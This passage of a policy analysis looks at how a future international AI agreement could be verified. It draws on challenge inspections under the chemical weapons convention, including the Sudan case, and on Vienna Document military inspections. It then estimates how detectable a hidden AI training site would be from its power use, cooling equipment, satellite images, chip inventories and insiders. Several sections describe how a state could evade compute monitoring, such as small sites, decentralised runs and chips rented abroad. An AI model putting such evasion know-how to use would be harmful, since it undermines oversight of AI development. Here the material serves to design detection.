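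The gentler procedures also had some success. In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria, which visited Douma after the 2018 attack and concluded that the weapon had contained reactive chlorine. Its job was to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not to search for the store it came from. The OPCW has also sent experts to Britain, Germany and Ukraine, which wanted help with attacks or threats against them. Gentler procedures work well when the victim controls the site, but when the suspect controls it, as the operator of a hidden training site would, inspectors need a right of access that does not depend on the suspect's goodwill.

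### Sudan and the requests for clarification

Sudan's army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. Human Rights Watch, citing an investigation by France 24, said the army might have used chlorine twice in September 2024, including at an oil refinery north of Khartoum. In April 2025 the United States announced its own finding that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons, and Sudan set up a national committee to investigate. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reported that the committee told the OPCW in July 2026 that it had found no evidence at the places it examined.

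The American ambassador replied that domestic mechanisms were no substitute for independent verification, and asked Sudan to give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access". A challenge inspection is designed to provide that access, but the United States did not request one. Sudan's foreign ministry said it had invited American experts to check the claims and received no answer.

More evidence appeared in September, when the Washington Post described documents that pointed to 290 chemical munitions and two sites for making and testing them, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Middle Eastern security officials had supplied the documents. The experts the newspaper consulted found them credible but said proof would require access to the sites and witnesses. A separate team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals,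 but could not establish that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

In November, Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, said that some states had asked for clarification under Article IX and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. When a party asks for clarification through the Council, the Council forwards the question within 24 hours and the suspected state must answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting party can ask for more, and the Council can have experts examine the available information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting party can seek a special session of all the parties.

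None of these steps gets an inspector into a suspected weapons plant. Belgium complained in October that Sudan's replies did not match the gravity of the reports, according to Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026). Requesting clarification can still be useful, because an evasive answer gives other governments a better reason to support an inspection later.

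The best explanation so far for why Sudan has not been inspected is that gentler procedures exist. The war is probably another reason, since inspectors would need safe passage to the sites. The need to protect intelligence is a weaker reason now that newspapers have published much of the material. But publication has also made it more likely that inspectors would find nothing, because Sudan has had three months to move any munitions. A government cannot easily justify a request while keeping its evidence secret, but publishing the evidence first warns the suspect.

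A vote to stop an inspection would probably fail. Sudan and the United States both have seats on the Council until May 2027, but neither could vote on an American request to inspect Sudan. Nine abstentions among the other 39 members would be enough to defeat the vote.

### Could an unused right still deter?

A right of inspection may deter violations even if no one uses it. A government that could face inspectors within five days might decide not to build a secret weapons plant, and outsiders would never hear of the decision. Violations are easier to count than abandoned plans, so the public record understates deterrence.

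Some governments have taken the possibility of a challenge inspection seriously. The United States hosted a practice inspection in 2001, and in 2004 a US defence programme published guidance for sites that might have to receive inspectors at short notice. These preparations show that a state could expect an inspection, but not that this expectation prevented a violation.

Better evidence might come from minutes or testimony showing that officials in a weapons programme cancelled or shrank a project because they feared a challenge inspection. Syria's new government may hold internal records from Assad's time, but these could equally show that his officials thought nobody would dare to request one. Comparing secret chemical programmes before and after 1997 would be less convincing, because the convention introduced declarations and routine inspections at the same time as challenge inspections.

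Syria is strong evidence that the right does not always deter, since Assad kept undeclared chemicals and used chemical weapons while a party to the convention. Deterrence also depends on whether a government believes someone will request an inspection. Tucker warned that the longer the right goes unused, the more politically charged a request becomes and the more proof others will expect. If he is right, an AI agreement should make inspections on suspicion common from the start, even over minor doubts.

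### Visas, aircraft and unpaid dues

Many parties have also not made the practical arrangements that an inspection would need. A request must name a point of entry, but 51 of the 193 parties had not designated one by May 2025, according to the OPCW. Twenty parties had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 29 issued visas valid for a year or less, although the convention requires at least two years. About half had made no arrangement for clearing the OPCW's unscheduled flights. Any of these gaps could use up hours that the timetable allows for travel.

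Inspectors also normally leave after seven years. The OPCW trains them for challenge inspections, but they can learn only from exercises because there has never been a real one. Since late 2024 the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors, which has helped preserve experience.

Money became the more urgent problem in November 2026. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Dallafior told staff that operational work would pause in December and warned that operations could stop from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The shortage also left less money to send independent inspectors to Sudan, which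 the United States was pressing for harder than any other government.

An AI inspectorate could reduce this risk by having members pay in advance into a reserve for inspections on suspicion. The convention's inspection procedure has no such safeguard, but Part X lets a government ask the Director-General, before it files a request, whether the Secretariat can act immediately. If the Secretariat cannot, the Director-General must say when it is likely to be able to.

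## The Vienna Document, where inspections on request became ordinary

Since 1987, European armies have opened their exercises to foreign inspectors at about a day and a half's notice, under the Stockholm Document of 1986 and its successor, the Vienna Document. Governments on both sides of the Cold War soon began sending inspectors, which makes these rules the main counter-example to the chemical treaty, whose right to request inspections has gone unused. But the rules did not stop Russia from massing an army near Ukraine and invading in 2022.

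During the Cold War, each side feared that the other might disguise an attack as an exercise. The United States, Canada and every European state except Albania therefore agreed in Stockholm to announce exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks 42 days ahead. The agreement is politically binding, which means governments gave their word without signing a treaty. Its successor now covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the threshold has fallen to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

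Soviet practice changed quickly. Within days of the rules taking effect, the Warsaw Pact had invited Western observers to nine exercises planned for 1987. NATO sources told the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) that this was more than in the previous ten years combined.

### What a host must accept

Under the Stockholm text, which the historical archive CVCE reproduces, a state could request an inspection wherever it thought compliance was "in doubt". Observers came by invitation, but the host had to agree to an inspection unless it had filled its quota for the year. The requesting state had to give reasons, but a dispute about whether they were valid could not "prevent or delay" the inspection. The request went directly from one government to the other, without passing through a council.

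| Step or limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Host's reply | Within 24 hours of the request |
| Inspectors enter the country | Within 36 hours of the request |
| Inspection ends | Within 48 hours of reaching the area |
| Size of team | Up to four inspectors, who may split into two groups |
| Inspections a state must accept | Three a year, and only one from the same state |
| Costs | The host pays, apart from travel to and from the point of entry |

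The requesting state names an area rather than a building, and the area can be as large as a whole army would need for an exercise. Inspectors may survey it by land, by air or both, with an escort. If they fly, one of them may check the navigation instruments at any time, so the crew cannot easily mislead them about their location. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that negotiators spent many hours on such procedures to ensure that an American team over the Soviet Union would be flown where it wanted to go.

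The host may deny inspectors access to "sensitive points", military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, so an inspector can count the tanks in a field but has no right to look inside them. These restricted areas should be as few and small as possible, and the host may not use them to hide an exercise that it should have announced.

### Requests without an accusation

The first Vienna Document, of 1990, kept these rules and added evaluation visits, in which foreign officers check the figures a state has supplied about its forces. A state must accept one such visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15. Under the 1990 text, also in CVCE, the host gets five days' notice and each visit can last at most 12 hours. The visits are close to routine inspections, since they start from what the host has declared.

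The 1992 version still required a state to have doubts and explain them. The 1994 version, reprinted in IFSH's *OSCE-Yearbook 1995/1996* (1997), dropped both conditions, so any state can now ask to inspect any area where exercises take place. A government with a serious suspicion makes the same request as one that merely wants to use its turn, and the host cannot tell the difference from the form.

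Later versions changed the inspection rules less. The 1999 text, in CVCE (2005), allows teams from up to three countries and gives them 14 days to send every state a report. A host that cannot receive inspectors because of circumstances beyond its control must explain those circumstances in detail and, if possible, estimate how long they will last. According to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, the current version took effect on 1 December 2011 after an 11-year deadlock. It kept the quota of three inspections.

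### From Minsk in 1987 to a yearly habit

In late August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. It was the first inspection under the Stockholm Document, and the first time the Soviet Union had admitted American inspectors to its territory as a matter of right. A year later, four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

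Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, reviewed 18 inspections, which means there were at least four or five a year on average in the four years before the Vienna Document took over. The inspection reports suggested that states meant to follow the rules, although there were occasional rumours that some inspections had not respected the spirit of the rules.

The maximum number of inspections is much higher today. More than fifty states have territory in the zone that the Vienna Document covers, so a quota of three each allows over 150 a year. The actual number is lower, because there is little reason to inspect some states, such as Monaco. But the OSCE describes visits under the document as frequent, and some states have filled their quotas early in the year.

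### Why governments used the right

The quota reassures the host because three inspections of 48 hours each take only six days a year, and the limit of one per requesting state prevents a hostile neighbour from sending team after team. It also gives other governments a reason to ask early, since the three inspections go to whoever asks first and a state that waits for strong evidence may find none left.

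Inspections are also cheap. A government needs four officers, plane tickets and two days, and its own army can supply the officers. OPANAL never had inspectors to send under the 1967 Tlatelolco text, and OPCW inspectors depend on a budget that the organisation's largest contributor has not fully paid. Vienna Document inspections need no international staff, so they can continue when the OSCE is short of money.

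Reciprocity makes inspectors easier to accept, since each host can send its own officers in return. But it cannot explain why the Vienna Document differs from the chemical treaty, because the right to request inspections is just as reciprocal there.

Removing the need for an accusation probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation either, because the 18 inspections that Schärli reviewed took place when the requesting state still had to have doubts and give its reasons. Those inspections also had much less at stake than chemical ones. A host caught holding an unannounced exercise would have been embarrassed but could have blamed a clerical error, whereas a secret nerve-agent plant would have been one of the gravest violations of international law. Governments may find it easier to request many inspections over minor matters than a single inspection over a very serious one.

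Frequent use also makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating. In the earlier example, North Korea's refusal raised the probability of cheating from 50% to 90% if an innocent state would refuse one time in ten. Suppose that years of routine acceptance cut innocent refusals to one in fifty. The same refusal would then raise the probability to about 98%.

The pandemic showed how easily this effect can disappear. According to the Arms Control Association, many states stopped hosting inspections from 2020, citing COVID-19, and some were still not hosting them in early 2023. When innocent states refuse as often as guilty ones, a refusal is no evidence of guilt. An AI agreement that excused hosts during emergencies would need a substitute, such as cameras already in place or inspectors living in the country.

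### How Russia got round the rules

Before 2022, Russia used several gaps in the rules, including the exemption for exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved. A government need not announce these exercises in advance, or invite observers unless they last more than 72 hours. In February 2014, as its forces were taking over Crimea, Russia put about 150,000 troops on a surprise readiness test. Armies do need to test their readiness, but the exemption also lets a government assemble a large force before it has to tell anyone.

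The threshold left another gap. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad in 2017, just under the 13,000 at which states must invite observers. Western governments believed the real number was far higher and that Russia had divided one large exercise into several smaller ones on paper. A company or government could try the same with a training run by declaring its parts as separate jobs.

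Russia and Belarus also weakened the quota. According to the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025), they often used up their allocations early in the year and invited each other for visits, which left fewer places for other states. The negotiators of 1986 seem to have foreseen this, since a chairman's statement attached to the Stockholm Document recorded that states would not use their alliances to "circumvent the purposes of the system of inspection", and specifically mentioned the limit of three. But the statement did not bar allies from inspecting each other. A rule excluding allies' visits from the quota would have closed this gap.

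In April 2021, during the first Russian build-up near Ukraine, Sweden and Estonia doubted that Russia was reducing its forces near Voronezh as expected, and both sent inspectors to check. The European Leadership Network reported that they found no evidence of supplies, equipment or vehicles being brought in. That may well have been true of the places they saw on those days, but Russia invaded ten months later, so a clean result in one area was a poor guide to what the government would do next.

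The Vienna Document has a separate procedure for unusual military activity that lets a worried state demand an explanation and then a meeting. Ukraine used it in 2014, 2021 and 2022. In February 2022 Russia did not attend the meeting Ukraine had called and continued to deny that it planned to invade. Inspectors could have added little by then, because commercial satellites had been photographing the troops for months and the dispute was about what Russia intended to do with them.

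This is a serious failure for an agreement meant to build confidence, but it does less damage to the case for inspecting AI sites. Moving troops within one's own country is usually legal, and becomes a threat only if the government means to attack. A training run above an agreed limit would be a violation whatever its owner intended. Inspectors would have to establish whether such a run had taken place or was under way, which suits them better than predicting a war.

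Ukraine also showed that the right to inspect a country does not protect inspectors from armed groups that its government does not control. In 2014 the government invited foreign military visitors to observe the situation in the east of the country. Russian-backed separatists took a German-led team of eight hostage, and the OSCE had to mediate.

### What is left of the regime

According to the European Leadership Network, Russia suspended its part in the yearly exchange of military data a few weeks before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2023, 52 of the 57 states still supplied their data on time. States still apply the Vienna Document selectively, but it no longer gives the West a reliable way to look at Russia's army, the one it worries about most.

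Attempts to modernise the text have failed because the two sides wanted it at different times. Russia made proposals before 2014, when the United States and its allies had little interest. When NATO members became open to an update in the later 2010s, Russia withdrew its proposals and demanded that they first end their policy of containment. Even modest changes stalled. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) suggested rules for inspectors' use of GPS and other mobile devices, and talks on using drones to observe exercises. Under the 1999 text, inspectors need the host's consent for any equipment beyond a short list that includes cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. An AI agreement that listed its inspectors' tools by name would soon become outdated in the same way.

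The OSCE itself is weak. Its members last agreed a full budget in August 2021, and the OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes an "existential crisis" at the start of 2024. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, objected to giving the organisation any part in verifying future agreements, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). Sputnik's Chinese edition reported that she called the idea "absolutely unacceptable" given Russia's experience with the OSCE's monitors in Ukraine. Her objection to an independent role for the organisation does not by itself rule out inspections of one state by another, which is how the Vienna Document has always worked.

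### Tanks in a field and chips in a building

An officer in a helicopter can see much of what matters about an exercise by 13,000 soldiers in an afternoon, because it takes place mostly outdoors. A training run happens inside a closed building, where a visitor sees the same racks whatever the chips are computing. The Vienna Document's exception for sensitive installations barely limits its inspectors, because tanks have to come out to exercise, but the same exception in an AI agreement could put every site worth inspecting off limits.

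Ownership also differs. The inspected troops belong to the government that agreed to inspections, so it can order them to cooperate and decide which secrets to risk. Many large data centres belong to companies, and one building may hold the work of hundreds of customers who have not agreed to them. Europe's armies did not have to protect trade secrets from inspectors, so their experience offers no model for doing so, and the chemical treaty's rules on managed access are more useful.

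The Vienna Document is a better guide to how inspections could start. Governments could begin with short visits to registered sites, under a quota for each state and with no need to give a reason. Officials would gain practice in receiving inspectors, and companies would learn what to cover and what to show. A later request to see an unregistered building would still be an accusation, because it would imply that the state should have declared the building. But the request would come from people the host had dealt with before, under a procedure it had already followed without harm.

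## How an unregistered training site could be found

Under the Vienna Document, a government requesting an inspection only has to name an area where troops exercise, but to ask about an unregistered training site, it must first identify a particular building. A site able to finish a large run within a year would leave several signs, including its power supply, cooling equipment and chip purchases, but each of these could also belong to an ordinary business. A well-founded request would therefore combine different kinds of evidence, preferably including an account from someone who has worked inside.

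### The size of the target

Take a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents, running in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day

At that rate the site needs about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the research institute maps AI data centres, most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. Using it would cut the time to about 73 days if utilisation stayed the same.

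The site would also need about 28 megawatts (MW) of electricity before cooling. This estimate assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the middle of the range from two papers that estimated the power needed for 100,000 H100s with their servers and network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimated about 130 MW, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimated closer to 150 MW.

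The power needed for 20,000 H100-equivalents varies considerably with the type of chip. In December 2025 Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI counts those chips as roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, so 20,000 would need only about 16 MW. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Chinese chips and needs 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate 20,000 would need 42 MW, so a state that relied on less efficient chips would have a more conspicuous site.

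The signs of an unregistered site are also getting fainter. Scher and Thiergart noted that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year, so the power needed to exceed a fixed computing limit halves roughly every 18 months.

### Compared with a nuclear plant

The common objection that AI sites are smaller, more mobile and more dual-use than nuclear ones is mostly wrong about size. The largest AI data centre in November 2026, at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

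A 28 MW training site needs less than 3% as much power as New Carlisle, but far more than a small enrichment plant. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort. It takes about 5,000 units to turn natural uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. To do this in a year, a plant's centrifuges would need an average of 29 kilowatts, about a thousandth of what the training site needs. Older centrifuges and the plant's other equipment could multiply that several times, but the total would still be far below 28 MW. Iran was well into building its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain when Western governments revealed it in September 2009.

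A small plutonium reactor is a closer match, since North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon gives off roughly 25 MW of heat. But nuclear work also leaves physical traces that computation does not, which makes cheating easier to detect.

The building cannot be moved either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that an AI data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. The very large sites in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Smaller sites may be quicker. Because the chips usually arrive last, outsiders may have a year or more to notice a new building before it can compute anything.

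A few dozen lorries could move the chips. Installed in eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, 20,000 H100s weigh some 325 tonnes. But they would be useless until they reached another building with 28 MW of power and enough cooling. The British navy had an easier task in 1982 because it could move a nuclear depth charge to any suitable ship in the task force.

From outside, a data centre training a banned model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A register makes this less of a problem, because a state that fails to declare a large data centre has broken the agreement whatever the machines are doing. Outsiders then need to show only that a building holds a large data centre and that it isn't on the register. Inspectors on site can investigate what the chips have computed.

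### Methods that need no access

Two surveys set out most of the options. In 2024, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten:

- **Without the suspected state's cooperation:** remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence
- **With access:** inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers
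- **With new rules for hardware:** chips that report their location, and chips that report unauthorised use

The first suspicion of an undeclared site would have to come mainly from methods that need no cooperation. Chips with built-in reporting could also help, but only once manufacturers add the feature, and millions of chips already in use lack it.

A year later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They thought a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weak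 points.

An unregistered site will have no taps or sensors fitted, so the layers that depend on them can help only indirectly, by confirming that the chips at registered sites are where they should be. The layers that rely on people can uncover a hidden site directly and need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues classed satellite images and public records as useful supplements, less robust than any of the six layers.

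Governments may already be better at finding unregistered training sites than outsiders can tell. But IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other states' help, which suggests that it considers existing methods inadequate.

### Electricity supply

A hidden site still needs electricity. Data centres draw power at a fairly constant rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility's records could therefore show a steady 28 MW load, but not what was causing it.

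Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large cold stores and some factories have the same flat pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which is well over twice the load of the example site. It also cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW. That estimate is probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese sites.

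Energy records can also put a rough limit on how much computing a site has done, as Wasil and colleagues suggested. The limit is loose unless inspectors know the type of chip. Based on the figures for Abilene and Horinger, the same amount of electricity could support more than two and a half times as much computing at one site as at the other.

The bigger difficulty is getting the records, which belong to utilities in the suspected state. That state can order the utilities to withhold them, so a foreign government would probably need spies or intercepted data. A site with its own power station might not appear in the records, although satellite images often show gas turbines and their exhaust stacks. An unexplained constant load is good evidence that some large installation is running, but weak evidence that it is training AI.

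### Waste heat and cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a 28 MW site has to shed about 28 MW of heat continuously. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started operating. However, flying a drone requires access to the country's airspace, and many factories also give off a lot of heat.

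Cooling equipment is often more informative than heat because analysts can count it. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of the fans on its roof or beside its walls. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model put the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

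Power estimates based on a data centre's visible cooling equipment can be wrong. An early estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin came out at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for one building, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 28 MW site from a 5 MW one, but not to check a declaration closely.

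Smaller sites have less distinctive equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on three sizes of site with the time each would need to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size | 289 days |
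| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

The sites that are hardest to see are also too slow to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP on their own. If governments chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass it in 29 days, and satellites would be much less useful. The choice of limit is likely to affect detection more than any improvement in cameras.

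### Construction and satellite images

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit largely on this test, but acknowledge that a single analysis cannot show the smallest site an intelligence agency could find. They also stress that nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test. They think that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the example site's 20,000, cannot be ruled out, though sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

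In satellite images, analysts look for a combination of cooling units, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. A warehouse can be just as large, but usually has lorries and loading bays around its edges. Repeated images also show when builders clear the land, put on the roof and install equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such images with company announcements for one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the images did not match the announcements. An analyst could check a state's declaration in the same way.

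Checking a known site is much easier than searching a country. Commercial images cost from about $15 per square kilometre, so one set of images covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. Spy satellites and free low-resolution images can narrow the search, but most sites are found after a tip. Epoch AI learned from a news report that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers looked there for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

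This method depends heavily on openness. Newspapers report new projects, companies publicize them, and American local governments publish permits that list generators. A state hiding a site would suppress all three. Even with these sources, Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. It concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW, so the best public map of AI data centres might well omit a 28 MW site even if nobody had tried to hide it.

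A clear image of cooling plant, generators and a substation is strong evidence of a data centre, but it is weaker evidence that the data centre holds AI chips, and it does not show who is using them. An image also cannot prove a violation until somebody compares it with the register. A series of images can still be persuasive, as they were with North Korea's disguised waste stores.

### Chip sales, customs records and suppliers

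Customs records can show that a country is importing more AI chips than its registered sites need. Such accounting is possible because the supply chain is narrow. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

Smuggling into China shows how many chips can evade American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power and enough for 33 sites of the size in the example. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000.

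These figures can support either side. Smugglers have gotten large numbers of chips past controls run by the country that designs them. But investigators found evidence of many of the missing chips, even though the people involved had strong reasons to hide it. The smugglers were also evading a foreign government, and often didn't need to hide the chips from the government at their destination. So the record is a better guide to whether a determined state could acquire extra chips than to whether it could run them unnoticed.

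A worldwide inventory would need to be extraordinarily accurate to reveal a single hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. Clerical errors, broken chips and unsold stock could easily produce a gap of 20,000 chips, which is 0.1% of the total.

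New chips are easier to account for than old ones. If an agreement tracked every AI chip from the factory, a hidden site would have to rely on chips sold before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that the search for hidden sites would matter most at the start. Inspectors can't tell from a gap in the inventory alone where the missing chips are, so its main use is to justify a closer search or to support other evidence about a particular building.

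Suppliers of other equipment can sometimes provide the site's address. A standard design for 8,192 chips uses 292 large network switches, so 20,000 chips would need about 700. The site would also need transformers, pumps and cooling plant, delivered to one place and often installed by the manufacturer's engineers. These companies sell the same goods to banks, cloud providers and factories, so an order is better evidence of a site's size and location than of its purpose. Wasil and colleagues also proposed asking banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do with transactions that suggest money laundering. These reports could expose a front company if the banks are in a country willing to share them.

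### Staff and whistleblowers

A large training run needs people on site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many faults in such clusters need a technician to clean a fibre-optic cable or unplug a part and plug it back in. This need for hands-on repair is the main reason Teague and colleagues judged underwater data centres a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement. A hidden site on land would also need builders, electricians and guards, and somebody would have to design the model.

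An insider can supply what no satellite can, such as the type of chip, the name of the customer and the purpose of the work. Scher and Thiergart rated human intelligence as highly feasible and available within a year. The chance that someone comes forward depends on how many people know and how likely each is to talk:

chance of at least one informant = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of people who know about the site and p is each person's chance of informing outsiders within a year. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance, the total is 87%. If loyalty or fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, it falls to 18%. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a military unit where everyone faces the same threats. Baker and colleagues make the same point when they say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

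Rewards can make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in a 2016 settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people who had exposed it later received $83 million in awards, according to Wasil and colleagues. Those whistleblowers were protected by their own government, but somebody who exposes a state's secret training site would be informing on that government, and might need to leave the country with their family first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its options. Regular interviews by foreign officials would also let employees speak without having to seek anyone out.

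Testimony can also be false, because an informant may be mistaken, want a reward or be working for a rival government. But testimony from a credible insider who gives details others can check is probably the best single ground for requesting an inspection.

### Training spread over several sites

Everything so far assumes that the chips are in one place. Decentralised training could leave fewer chips in each building, making each one harder to detect. Newer methods reduce the need for fast links by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send the other sites a compressed summary of the changes. In February 2025, *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) described a Google DeepMind method that used these links about 100 times more efficiently.

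The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If the leading runs use about 10^27 FLOP, the decentralised run used about 10^24, a hundredth of a 10^26 limit. Even that run used specialised AI chips. Training one leading model on ordinary phones and computers instead would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, by an estimate the essay cites, and no government could organise that secretly.

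Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that the industry is increasingly focused on training across several buildings and campuses, with Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples. These large-company projects differ from the volunteer-style runs because a few enormous campuses with fast private links can behave almost like one data centre. They show that distance is no longer a firm barrier, but not that many small sites could do the same work at a reasonable cost.

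Decentralised training, which splits a run across several sites, threatens satellite detection more than other methods of finding a run. The developer must still obtain the chips, the total electricity use does not fall, and using more buildings usually means that more people know about the run. An agreement could count linked sites as one when applying the size threshold for registration. Inspectors would also need permission to follow the links to other sites, since a request that named a single building would uncover only a fraction of the run.

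### Chips rented abroad

A state can also use chips in another country by renting computing power over the internet. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips this way at data centres outside China, without importing them.

The signs described above don't help here, because the building may be well known and even registered. Colossus 1, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic uses it, and a satellite image would look the same whoever the tenant was. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes cannot tell who is using a data centre or how much of it they use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, including what they rent, but it relies partly on the companies' own disclosures and financial filings, which a secret military customer would not provide.

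If the site is rented, the best evidence would be the landlord's records of who signed the contract, who paid, and how many chips they used for how long. A requesting party would have to ask the country where the chips are. That country may have done nothing wrong and may be quite willing to help, which could make a rented site easier to investigate than one in the suspected country itself. Identifying the real customer behind a chain of companies would be harder, and payment records would be more useful than photographs.

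### Why one weak sign is poor grounds for a request

Suppose a country has 1,000 large power users, and two of them are hidden training sites. Analysts screen all 1,000 for a suspicious pattern, such as constant electricity demand. The screen has a 90% chance of flagging each hidden site and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

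| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden training sites | 2 | 1.8 |
| Other large power users | 998 | 49.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 51.7 |

Only 1.8 of the 51.7 flagged sites are real, or about 3.5%. Innocent sites are so much more common that even the screen's small error rate produces far more false alarms than discoveries. A government that demanded an inspection of every flagged site would be wrong about 28 times for each time it was right. Under the Vienna Document's quota of three inspections a year, it would need about 17 years to visit them all.

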